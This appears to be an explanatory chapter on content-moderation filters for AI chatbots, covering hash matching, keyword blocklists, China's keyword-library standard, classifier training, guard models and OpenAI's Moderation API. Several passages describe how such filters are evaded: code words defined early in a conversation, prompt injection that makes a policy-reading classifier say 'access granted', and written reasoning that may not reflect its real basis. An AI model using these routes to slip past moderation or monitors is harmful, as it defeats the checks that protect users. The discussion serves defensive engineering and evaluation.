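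### Matching known images

A filter can check images by comparing their fingerprints, called hashes. An exact hash function turns the contents of a file into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Identical files have identical hashes, and different files practically never share one, so a company can check uploads against a list of hashes of illegal images without possessing the images. But resizing an image or saving it again at a lower quality completely changes its exact hash.

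A perceptual hash is designed to change only slightly when the picture does. One simple method shrinks the image to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. In each row it compares each square with its neighbour and records which is brighter, giving eight bits per row and 64 in total. The filter counts how many bits differ between two hashes. A resized copy might differ in 4 of the 64, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half. If the operator sets the limit at 10, the copy matches. A higher limit catches copies that have been edited more heavily, but it also matches more unrelated pictures. Mirroring or cropping an image can change so many bits that this simple method misses the copy.

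Companies use hash matching mainly to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including images, which OpenAI's sexual/minors category cannot check. Thorn, a US non-profit, sells the detection product Safer to more than 80 platforms. According to Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026), customers ran 415.4 billion files through it in 2025, and about 1.46 million, or roughly one in 285,000, matched hashes of verified CSAM. The hash lists held 6.3 million image hashes and 64 million video hashes by then.

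A classifier in the same product marked a further 3.84 million files as possible new material. These files still need human review, and the number of real cases may be much lower. Hash matching could not have found any of them, because a hash list covers only files that someone has already verified. A newly generated image matches nothing on the list unless it closely resembles a known one. Hash matching is therefore more useful for images that users upload to a generative AI system than for images the system creates.

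### Three words and eight sentences

Suppose a chatbot's policy forbids threats of violence, and the operator enforces it with a blocklist of three words: "bomb", "kill" and "shoot". The filter ignores capitalization and matches only whole words. The table shows its results on eight invented sentences.

| | Sentence | Threat? | Listed word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I will kill you tomorrow." | Yes | kill | Correct flag |
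| 2 | "I'm going to shoot everyone in the office." | Yes | shoot | Correct flag |
| 3 | "You are the bomb!" | No | bomb | False positive |
| 4 | "The man shouted 'I will kill you', police said." | No | kill | False positive |
| 5 | "You won't live to see Friday." | Yes | None | False negative |
| 6 | "Pay up. I know which school your children go to." | Yes | None | False negative |
| 7 | "Which skills does the school teach?" | No | None | Correctly passed |
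| 8 | "What time does school finish?" | No | None | Correctly passed |

The filter flags four sentences, two of which are threats, so its precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. It finds two of the four threats, so its recall is also 50%.

The operator might add "school" to catch sentence 6. The next table compares the expanded list with the original list and with a cruder filter that also matches the three words inside other words, such as "kill" in "skills".

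| Version of the filter | Flagged | Threats among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words, matched anywhere | 5 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Three words, whole words only | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Four words, whole words only | 7 | 3 | 43% | 75% |

Adding "school" raises recall to 75%, but the filter now flags all four harmless sentences. A new term can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision falls whenever the newly flagged messages contain a smaller share of unwanted content than those already flagged. Only one of the three sentences added by "school" is a threat (33%), compared with 50% of those flagged before. A term with no innocent use would raise both measures, but people who write blocklists tend to start with the clearest words, so later additions are usually more ambiguous.

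Removing "bomb" from the list would raise precision on these eight sentences to 67% without affecting recall. But the filter would then miss any real bomb threat that contained no other listed word, so a test set this small is a poor guide to which terms to keep.

### Typical errors

Word boundaries prevent the error with "skills", but they don't help when a listed word is used with another meaning, as in the compliment in sentence 3. In April 2024, Facebook's filters treated the abbreviation "CP" as child pornography and blocked pages that used it for cerebral palsy. One charity, CP Teens UK, lost its page for a year.

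Names cause the same trouble. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer", which many people share. A report in the AI Incident Database describes tests of several names that stopped the chatbot's replies. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

Sentence 4 is a quotation. Journalists, teachers, people reporting abuse and people engaged in counter-speech (answering hateful or violent content to oppose it) all have to repeat the words they are writing about. If a user pastes in a racist message and asks a chatbot to help write a reply, a blocklist flags the request just as it would flag the original message. It may also flag the answer if the model repeats a slur.

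Sentences 5 and 6 convey a threat using only ordinary words, so no pattern for individual words will reliably catch them. Some people avoid listed words deliberately. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against online child sexual abuse, describes on its keyword list page how offenders invent codes to hide what they are trading. Generative AI makes this easier because a user can define a code word at the start of a conversation. The model can follow the code from then on, while the later messages contain only harmless words that a blocklist doesn't match.

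### The case for rules

Rules remain in use because they require little computation and are easy to control. Standard search algorithms can check a text for thousands of terms in a single pass, which takes far less computation than running a language model. The same text always gets the same result until someone edits the rules, whereas Perspective API's scores changed when Jigsaw retrained the model.

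A rule is also easy to audit. If a customer complains about a blocked message, the operator can point to the exact term responsible, whereas a confidence score of 0.83 doesn't show why the message was blocked. But outsiders usually can't inspect the list of blocked terms. The Internet Watch Foundation gives its terms only to members, and Thorn asks companies to apply for access. Publishing such a list would show offenders which words to avoid.

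An operator can add a term within minutes, without collecting examples or retraining a model. This is useful when a new slur or the name of a confidential project must be blocked the same day. Azure AI Content Safety, for example, lets customers add blocklists to its classifiers. But a rule added in a hurry can block harmless content. In February 2018, Google hurriedly patched its shopping search after weapons appeared in the results. The patch also blocked glue guns, Guns N' Roses merchandise and burgundy wine, because "burgundy" contains the letters "gun".

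### Thorn's child-safety terms

A shared list helps most in subjects where an operator is unlikely to know the vocabulary. Thorn's *Introducing the CSAM Keyword Hub* (2024) describes a free collection of more than 37,000 words and phrases in several languages, contributed by large online platforms. The terms relate to requesting and trading abuse material, and to grooming and sextorting children. Thorn suggests using them to block prompts and responses in generative AI tools, to estimate how common the problem is on a platform, or as part of a classifier's training data.

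Thorn sorts the terms into five tiers by how likely a match is to reveal a real violation, with tier 1 the most likely. It used machine-learning models to sort them, so even this rule-based tool depends partly on a classifier. Companies can switch sets of terms on and off. A company could reasonably block tier 1 matches, and either send tier 5 matches to a reviewer or ignore them unless another signal is present.

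The tiers are meant to manage the trade-off between precision and recall, but Thorn's announcement gives no error rates for any tier. Thorn tells companies that matches need further investigation for context, and recommends using other detection methods alongside the list. A company that blocked all 37,000 terms outright would probably turn away some survivors, parents and researchers along with offenders.

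### China's keyword library

China's current national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025.

The library should cover 17 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief or age, and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so a provider can distribute the remaining 7,500 as it chooses.

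The standard's figure of 10,000 keywords is guidance, not a requirement. It appears in an appendix of reference methods for safety assessments, and "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. The previous version, a February 2024 technical document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, placed the keyword library in its main text. Even there, the minimum size was a recommendation that did not affect the overall result of an assessment. Providers still have a practical reason to follow the new standard, because it supports the process of registering their services with the authorities.

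The main text of the standard includes keywords in its requirements but does not specify a number. Providers must check user input with methods such as keywords and classifiers. If a model runs on the user's device, the provider must check its output with a keyword library or similar technology and update the library regularly when the device is online.

Providers must also publish a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful content. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the new standard lets providers choose their own. If a provider counted every keyword match towards that limit, a student asking several questions about the history of terrorism could lose access to the service.

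The appendix also includes a test that discourages such crude blocking. Assessors ask the model at least 300 acceptable questions from a set covering subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity and religious belief, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A service that refused every question containing a sensitive word would probably exceed the 5% limit, since many acceptable questions on these subjects contain the same words as forbidden ones.

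In an overview of China's generative AI standards, CSET (2025) questions how closely developers will follow them while rushing to release new models.

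## Machine-learning classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of using a written list. People label thousands of texts as belonging to a harm category or not, and a training program adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Because nobody specifies which words matter, the network can catch a threat made of ordinary words, but it can also learn to treat a harmless word as a threat.

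Markov and colleagues described this process in 2022 for the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API. OpenAI has changed the service since, so their figures are out of date, but newer classifiers go through many of the same steps.

### Labelling the examples

Annotators can interpret "hateful" differently, and a network cannot learn a consistent pattern from conflicting labels. OpenAI's researchers therefore wrote detailed instructions with many borderline examples. They held regular sessions on texts that the hired annotators and the company's auditors had labeled differently, then clarified the instructions.

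For each category, the auditors checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled unwanted, to find where the annotators were too strict, and 10 that the current classifier scored above 50%, to find what the annotators had missed. The auditors would not see a text that both the annotators and the classifier had missed, so the audit probably made the labels look somewhat more complete than they were.

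The team also used classifiers to find bad labels. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. It then listed the texts whose scores did not match their labels. Auditors checked a random sample of the list, and if more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, annotators relabelled every text on the list.

### Finding rare examples

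In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% of texts fit any unwanted category, so annotators reading random texts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier is used to help choose which texts people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample, and OpenAI selected texts from it in three ways: at random, from those scoring above a threshold, and from those scoring closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

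To test active learning, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the newest model scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and the team selected about 2,000 of them for labelling. Batches selected by active learning contained 10 to 22 times as many unwanted texts as random samples, depending on the category. Hateful texts made up 3.09% of the active-learning batches and 0.17% of the random samples, or about 62 texts instead of 3 in every 2,000. After three rounds, the classifier trained with active learning had also improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples.

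The method is likely to miss harmful texts that the classifier scores near 0, because only the random draw can bring them to an annotator, and that draw rarely selects harmful text.

### Synthetic examples and real traffic

The team had almost no examples for some categories, so it used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write them. A prompt template for self-harm varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level, and required the text to include a random word such as "camera". The team used the results as a first training set. Later, for categories that still had too few examples, it prompted GPT-3 with real unwanted texts and had people label the output.

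The classifier got worse when the researchers added automatically labelled synthetic texts amounting to twice their existing training data. A smaller set of 69,000 curated examples, built partly from templates, improved its detection of hate. The table shows AUPRC on real traffic as the researchers added data to about 90,000 public examples.

| Category | Public data only | Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic |
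|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples raised the figure for hate by about a third but nearly halved the figure for graphic violence. Real traffic helped far more in every row. A company that wants a classifier for its own chatbot will probably gain more from labelling its own logs than from generating synthetic examples, if it has logs and permission to use them.

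The team also tried to use unlabelled traffic. They trained a second network to distinguish public texts from production texts using the classifier's internal representations, and penalised the classifier for representations that made this easy. This was meant to make the classifier rely on features common to both sources. When the only labelled data was public, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled production examples were available, it barely raised the self-harm score (0.621 to 0.632) and slightly lowered the hate score (0.843 to 0.818).

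### One network, eight outputs

The classifier was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that had been trained as a GPT model on a large amount of text. Such a model normally ends in a layer that predicts the next word. The researchers replaced that layer with eight small networks called heads, one for each category. Each head turned the transformer's representation of the text into a score. The scores were independent, so a text could score high for both hate and violence. The researchers found that the categories interfered with each other less with separate heads than with a single shared output layer.

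On OpenAI's public test set, OpenAI's classifier reached an AUPRC of 0.797 for hate, against 0.691 for Perspective API. On Jigsaw's own test data, Perspective scored higher on threats, 0.749 against 0.614, although the two definitions of a threat matched only roughly. Each classifier had an advantage on texts labelled under its own definitions. On two outside sets of hateful posts, OpenAI's classifier scored higher, but by smaller margins.

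### Learned false cues

An early version of the classifier could label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. Of the 21 training examples containing this phrase, 17 were hateful. One of the four acceptable examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants would lead to jail. A network that labels every example with the phrase as hateful gets 17 of the 21 right, so training does little to make it use the rest of the sentence.

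The word "black" caused similar errors. An early version classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and testers found high scores for hate and violence when the word described something other than people, as in "I hate black cats!" The symbol "#" also raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets.

The researchers looked for such cues by deleting pieces of a training text one at a time until its score fell below 0.8. The text left just before that point was the part that mattered most to the score. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. The team compared the remnants with keyword lists and other companies' classifiers, and estimated that about 97% were unsafe. The other 3% included full stops that added to the score and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised. An obscenity written with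 spaces between its letters shrank to "e s", which suggests that the classifier handled disguised words poorly. The method can only explain high scores, so it would not show why a harmful text scored low.

To correct the cues, the team wrote pairs of examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was labeled hateful when the subject was an ethnic group and safe when it was "black blanket". After that, neither the adjective nor the group alone was enough to predict the label. However, Markov and colleagues reported that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could still raise the sexual score.

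### Three designs compared

Newer filters also start from a pretrained language model, but they differ in their inputs and outputs. The table compares three designs, with sizes given in parameters. The speeds come from one test on the same graphics processor. The computing figures come from a different test and are in trillions of arithmetic operations per item.

| | Small encoder | Guard model | Policy-reading classifier |
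|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | Llama Guard 4 (12 billion), Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | gpt-oss-safeguard (21 or 117 billion), Shieldstral (3 billion) |
| Input | The text and a list of labels | The text, usually judged under built-in categories | The text and a written policy |
| Output | A score for each label | Usually a short written verdict | Reasoning and a verdict, or only a score |
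| Speed | 26 to 73 milliseconds | 423 to 486 milliseconds (Qwen3Guard) | Slow if it writes out reasoning |
| Computing per item | Not in the test, but by far the smallest model | 27 (Qwen3Guard) | 20 (Shieldstral) to 32 (larger gpt-oss-safeguard) |
| Changing the policy | Choose among trained labels | Usually retrain | Edit the text |

### Small encoders

An encoder turns text into numbers and cannot write a reply. It processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word can depend on later words. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small encoder whose input lists the possible labels, each with a marker, before the text to be classified. A small network then converts the encoder's representation at each marker into a score. A single pass classifies the text as safe or unsafe and identifies which of 14 harm categories it fits and which of 11 attack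 strategies it uses.

The developers tested GLiGuard and several guard models on public benchmarks, five for prompts and four for responses. The table shows average F1.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 |
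| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

GLiGuard's average scores nearly match those of models more than 20 times its size, but they slightly overstate its performance. Its developers tried several ways of combining its outputs and kept the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. This method flags a prompt if GLiGuard either labels it unsafe or assigns it to any harm category. It raised F1 on HarmBench from 95.8 to 99.0 but lowered it on OpenAI's 2022 test set from 73.0 to 69.0. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so flagging too much doesn't lower a filter's score there. On XSTest, a benchmark designed to expose excessive caution, GLiGuard scored 74.3 on responses, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard.

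GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to process a text of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. Part of the difference may come from the software used in the test, since a Qwen3Guard model half the size was no faster.

An operator can switch GLiGuard's labels on and off for each request. It is less clear whether the model works with labels it was not trained on, and Zaratiana and colleagues leave that test to future work.

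### Guard models

Later guard models followed the approach of Meta's Llama Guard (2023), a general language model trained further to write a verdict on a conversation. This further training takes few examples by the standards of language models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists about 14,000 training samples for the first Llama Guard, 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma and 87,000 for WildGuard. WildGuard's training data also include labels for whether a response refuses the request, so a company can count unnecessary refusals.

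A language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the network, so the length of the verdict can affect speed more than the size of the model does. ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but answers only yes or no, and it took 85 milliseconds on the 64-token text, a fifth of Qwen3Guard's time. Without a graphics processor, guard models take on the order of a second per check, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026).

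Newer models have changed the form of the output. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), assigns risk levels as well as categories. Its middle level, "controversial", lets an operator decide whether borderline content counts as unsafe. Iris Content Guard, released by the company Reflection in November 2026, returns to OpenAI's 2022 arrangement and outputs scores instead of a written verdict, with 14 for a user's request and 14 for the response. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe this design and report that they removed the last 14 of their language model's 32 layers after finding that the representation at layer 18 predicted violations better than the one at the final layer. The remaining network has 28.7 billion parameters but uses 3.2 billion for each token.

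Sources disagree about how easily developers can change a guard model's policy. The first Llama Guard took its list of categories from the prompt, and Meta still lets developers rewrite the category descriptions. But *TRACE* lists no version of Llama Guard as supporting custom categories. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers had to override Llama Guard 4's standard procedure, which applies Meta's own policy, to make the model apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. Developers can replace the policy's wording, but the model's training still reflects the original policy.

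### Policy-reading classifiers

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy and a text and return a verdict with its reasoning. Ordinary classifiers instead infer the policy from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for teenage users as prompts, which developers can adopt without training a model.

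The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. Training rewarded the model when its judgement matched that of human experts. OpenAI says it can update policies this way faster than it could retrain a classifier.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on an internal test with several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy, so this figure understates the model's accuracy on individual policies. With five policies, for example, a model that got each one right 86% of the time would get all five right about 47% of the time if its errors were unrelated. On the same test, OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. On the 2022 moderation test set, both sizes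 of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9%.

That last figure depends heavily on the policy. OpenAI used its own policies, and the labels in the test set follow an OpenAI taxonomy. When Ovalle and colleagues tested the larger model on the same test set with their own 14-category policy, its F1 was 61.9%. Other settings may also have differed, but even if a policy-reading classifier applies a different policy correctly, its outputs will differ from the labels.

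According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting, while Qwen3Guard wrote 12. To limit delay and computing, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that Safety Reasoner needs to check, or runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues. Safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computing in some OpenAI launches.

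Some newer models accept a policy but skip the reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present a 3-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI that answers a question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. The software compares the model's raw values for the two possible answers, *z*(yes) and *z*(no):

score = e^*z*(yes) ÷ (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

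If the value for "yes" is 2 higher than the value for "no", the score is 0.88. Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard both had an average F1 of 84.9% on safety benchmarks. On a test of unfamiliar categories, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. In that test, the correct answer for a text about kidnapping was "no" when the question was about physical violence, so a model that only detected harm in general would fail.

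Shieldstral needs a separate call for each question, and the researchers who applied Bluesky's rules made ten calls for every post. PolicyLM, a still smaller model from the company Musubi, scores several categories in one pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as fast enough for live chat, whereas models that write their answers take seconds for each check. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

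Written reasoning has a less obvious cost. Reasoning models tend to be nearly certain of their verdicts, right or wrong, so their scores cluster near 0 and 1. An operator who wants fewer false positives then has little room to adjust the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues measured how many harmful responses each model caught at two limits on the false positive rate:

| Model | Caught at a 10% limit | Caught at a 5% limit |
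|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral | 76.3% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 67.4% | 35.4% |

The test was built around the policy Iris was trained on, which gave Iris an advantage. A panel of language models labeled the test's responses. On public benchmarks with their original labels, Shieldstral's average F1 was higher than Iris's by 0.3 points on requests and 3.3 on responses. The steep drop for gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to attribute to the choice of policy, since both of its figures come from the same items and labels.

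### How their errors differ from those of rules

All three designs can respond to wording that nobody listed, which is their main advantage over a blocklist. GLiGuard flagged a message asking whether something would be less suspicious "on a dart or in tea", and another describing a plan to hide in a bathroom and "take everything" once everyone had left. Neither message contains a word that belongs on a blocklist. The benchmark counted both flags as errors, but Zaratiana and colleagues argue that its labels are more doubtful than GLiGuard's flags.

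The same model also makes mistakes that look like those of a keyword filter. It flagged "Like a gun?" as violence, "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. It flagged a request for marketing help because the message began with an instruction to ignore previous instructions. It also missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. A false cue is spread across millions of parameters, so nobody can look it up like a word on a list, and someone has to suspect it before they can test for it.

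Retraining shifted Perspective API's scores, and it can also make a classifier better at one task and worse at another. The synthetic examples made OpenAI's classifier better at detecting hate but worse at detecting graphic violence. When Calvi and colleagues added generated examples to Shieldstral's training data, recall on their test of unfamiliar categories rose from 46% to 95%, but precision fell from 91% to 76%, and F1 on an established benchmark fell from 88.5% to 87.1%. They recovered most of that loss by blending the parameters of several trained versions. An operator who installs a new version should therefore retest the old thresholds, even for categories the update was not meant to affect.

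Editing a written policy avoids retraining, but a new sentence can change verdicts on texts the editor did not have in mind. Policy-reading classifiers may also follow instructions in the text they are judging, because they are trained to follow written instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard say "access granted" against its system instructions. The smaller version resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat, a use it advises against, so the rate for classification could be quite different. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a newer policy-reading model for judging AI agents. Its prompt puts the policy in the system instruction and the material to be judged in a separate section marked as untrusted.

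### Whether written reasons explain a verdict

Unlike classifiers that return only a score, gpt-oss-safeguard also returns its reasoning, which helps operators write policies. If the reasoning shows that the model applied "weapon" to kitchen knives, the operator can add a sentence to the policy and run the text again.

The reasoning is less dependable as an account of why the model reached its verdict. OpenAI did not train the models to make their reasoning look good, because it wanted the text to remain informative about how they reach decisions. But it warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. A convincing explanation that cites a particular clause therefore does not establish that the clause affected the verdict. In Chance and Chang's experiment with reclaimed slurs, clearer definitions changed the models'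 explanations more than their decisions, which gives some reason for doubt.

An operator can test a classifier's explanation by changing what it cites. If the explanation attributes the verdict to one phrase, removing that phrase should change the verdict. Deleting a cited policy clause should also change it, unless another clause applies. Markov and colleagues did something similar when they cut texts down to 16 characters. The method also works on classifiers that give no reasons.

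A shorter explanation may be easier to check. AdaGuard's verdict lists the rules a text has broken, so a reviewer can compare the text with those rules without trusting the model's description of its own reasoning. The verdict can still be wrong. AdaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version judged 89% of cases correctly on one benchmark of custom policies and 72% on another.

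## How the OpenAI Moderation API works

The Moderation API returns scores for a text or an image, and the developer decides what to do with them. Its general classifier, `omni-moderation-latest`, is free and covers OpenAI's 13 harm categories. In November 2026 OpenAI added a second, restricted classifier that screens images only for child sexual abuse material.

### A single call

A developer can send the service one text, a batch of texts, or a combination of texts and images, according to OpenAI's Python reference page. An image file can be up to 20 MB. The classifier doesn't accept audio, so a company with a voice assistant would have to send transcripts. ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated speech, combines the API with its own tools, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI's post introducing the classifier.

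The reply contains an identifier, the name of the model and a list of results. Each result has four fields:

- `flagged` is the overall yes-or-no flag.
- `categories` holds a separate flag for each of the 13 categories.
- `category_scores` holds a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each category.
- `category_applied_input_types` shows whether each score is based on the text, the image, both or neither.

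The table shows five of the 13 categories in the result for the war-film frame in OpenAI's guide.

| Category | Flag | Score | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | Yes | 0.86 | Image |
| violence/graphic | No | 0.38 | Image |
| self-harm | No | 0.0011 | Image |
| harassment/threatening | No | 0.0022 | Nothing |
| hate | No | 0.0000003 | Nothing |

The overall flag for the frame is "yes". An application that reads only this flag can't distinguish a war film from a racist insult, so it also needs the category flags.

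OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds behind the flags. If each category has a fixed threshold, the example shows only that it is above 0.38 for graphic violence and no higher than 0.86 for violence. Developers can ignore the flags and apply their own limits to the scores. A children's website might reject anything above 0.3 for graphic violence, which would exclude this frame, while a film archive might ignore the violence category.

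The last column matters for the seven text-only categories. The guide says their scores will be 0, but in OpenAI's example they are slightly above 0. Threatening harassment, which the classifier doesn't check in images, even scores higher than self-harm, which it does. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the classifier examined the image for that category. The list of input types shows this, but a developer who stores only the scores loses it.

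Some categories, including hate, apply only to text, so when an image is submitted with a caption, only the caption is checked for them. A meme that pairs a racist drawing with harmless words would probably pass the hate check. A screenshot of a hateful message would probably pass too, unless the application first extracts the words with text-recognition software and submits them as text.

### Scores that come with an answer

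A developer can get scores for the prompt and the answer in an ordinary request to one of OpenAI's language models by adding a `moderation` setting that names the classifier. If the developer requests several alternative answers through the Chat Completions API, one of OpenAI's two interfaces for generating text, each answer gets its own result.

This saves a separate call, but the model still answers a prompt that the classifier flags. In *New feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer objects that there is no option to stop such a prompt from running. The developer writes that the scores help a company hide an answer it doesn't want to show, but "It doesn't protect you from OpenAI", which can act against customers whose users break its rules. To keep flagged prompts from reaching the model, a company has to send prompts to the standalone service first and wait for the result. OpenAI's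 *CSAM guidance* also recommends that requests include a stable identifier for each end user, such as a hashed username. This makes it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt the whole company's access.

The scores for a streamed answer arrive only at the end. An application can hold the text back until then, but users would no longer see the answer as it is generated. It could also send each finished paragraph to the standalone service, but this takes more calls, and OpenAI limits how many a customer can make.

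Moderation can fail even when the model answers normally, in which case the field for the prompt or the answer contains an error instead of scores. OpenAI's sample code stops if it finds an error in either field. A developer who copies only the lines that read the flags would lose this protection.

In agents, the scores cover tool call arguments (the data the model sends to a tool) and tool outputs that appear in the conversation. They don't cover tool names, tool descriptions, or the schemas that define the format of a tool's input and the model's answer. An application that lets customers write tool descriptions would have to check that text separately. Scoring these fields too would do little against prompt injection, because none of the 13 categories covers it.

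The classifier can also flag refusals and other careful answers. If a customer of the online pharmacy says they want to take an overdose, a good reply would mention suicide and give a helpline number. An application that automatically hides flagged answers could replace that reply with an error message.

### Updates and calibration

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Perspective API's users faced the same problem when Jigsaw retrained it.

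Developers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version. OpenAI's API reference, *Moderations*, lists only one, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, alongside `omni-moderation-latest` and two names for the older text-only models. OpenAI still described the dated version as the Moderation API's model in June 2026, so `omni-moderation-latest` probably refers to the same model for now. The result may not show when that changes, since the model field in the war-film example contains only `omni-moderation-latest`. Developers who use that name can detect a change by periodically rescoring a fixed set of messages.

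OpenAI built the September 2024 version on its GPT-4o model and calibrated the scores, which means adjusting them to match the actual probability of a violation. Of the texts that score 0.7 for harassment, for example, about 70% should be harassment. OpenAI said that calibrated scores would also be much more consistent across future versions.

Calibration depends on the mix of content, however. In a gaming chat where friends trade mock insults, far fewer than 70% of the messages that score 0.7 may be real harassment. Companies need to check the scores against their own traffic before treating them as probabilities.

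### OpenAI's accuracy figures

OpenAI published an AUPRC for each category in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

| Category | AUPRC, text only |
|---|---|
| sexual | 0.950 |
| violence | 0.875 |
| sexual/minors | 0.872 |
| self-harm | 0.841 |
| harassment | 0.832 |
| self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| violence/graphic | 0.822 |
| hate | 0.790 |
| illicit | 0.747 |
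| illicit/violent | 0.725 |
| hate/threatening | 0.711 |
| self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| harassment/threatening | 0.637 |

Every subcategory has a lower AUPRC than its parent category. This matters to operators because the subcategories mostly cover the more serious harms. The gap doesn't prove that the classifier is worse at recognising threats than insults, because threats are probably rarer in the test data, which would lower AUPRC by itself. OpenAI doesn't give the base rates, so readers can't tell how much of the gap they explain.

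OpenAI published these figures in June 2026, but they come from tests it ran for the model's release in September 2024. It notes that the tests don't cover newer datasets. They also cover only text, although six of the categories accept images, so the document gives no accuracy figure for the kind of check shown in the war-film example.

It is also unclear which texts the figures describe. The document mentions OpenAI's own public test set and four outside datasets, including tweets, posts from a white supremacist forum and Reddit comments, but the table has only one column of results. It also mentions a comparison with Perspective API but doesn't give Perspective's scores. The figure for hate is close to the 0.797 that OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 for the earlier classifier. The two tests may have used different texts or labels, so the similar figures are not firm evidence that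 there has been little progress on hate in English.

For a developer who relies on the built-in flags, the document's main omission is how often those flags miss harmful texts or wrongly flag harmless ones at the thresholds they use. A company therefore has to measure both error rates on its own messages.

OpenAI's 2024 post describes an internal test of 40 languages, in which the new model did better than its predecessor in 98% of them (all but one). The average improvement was 42%, and the score for Telugu, a language of southern India, rose 6.4-fold. If this refers to AUPRC, the measure in the post's chart, the older model must have scored below 0.16 in Telugu, because no AUPRC can exceed 1. The large increase therefore mostly reflects how poor the old model was. A company choosing a filter can learn more from OpenAI's finding that the new model did better in ten languages, including Spanish,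 Chinese and Vietnamese, than the old one did in English.

The June 2026 document gives no scores by language. It warns that the model may be biased towards certain demographic groups, so changing the group named in a sentence could change the sentence's score, but it includes no measurement of this effect.

### The classifier for child abuse images

OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM and not to send suspected CSAM to `omni-moderation-latest`, which can't check images for it. Until November 2026, OpenAI's guidance directed developers to hash matching for known images and to other companies' classifiers, including one from Google, for new ones.

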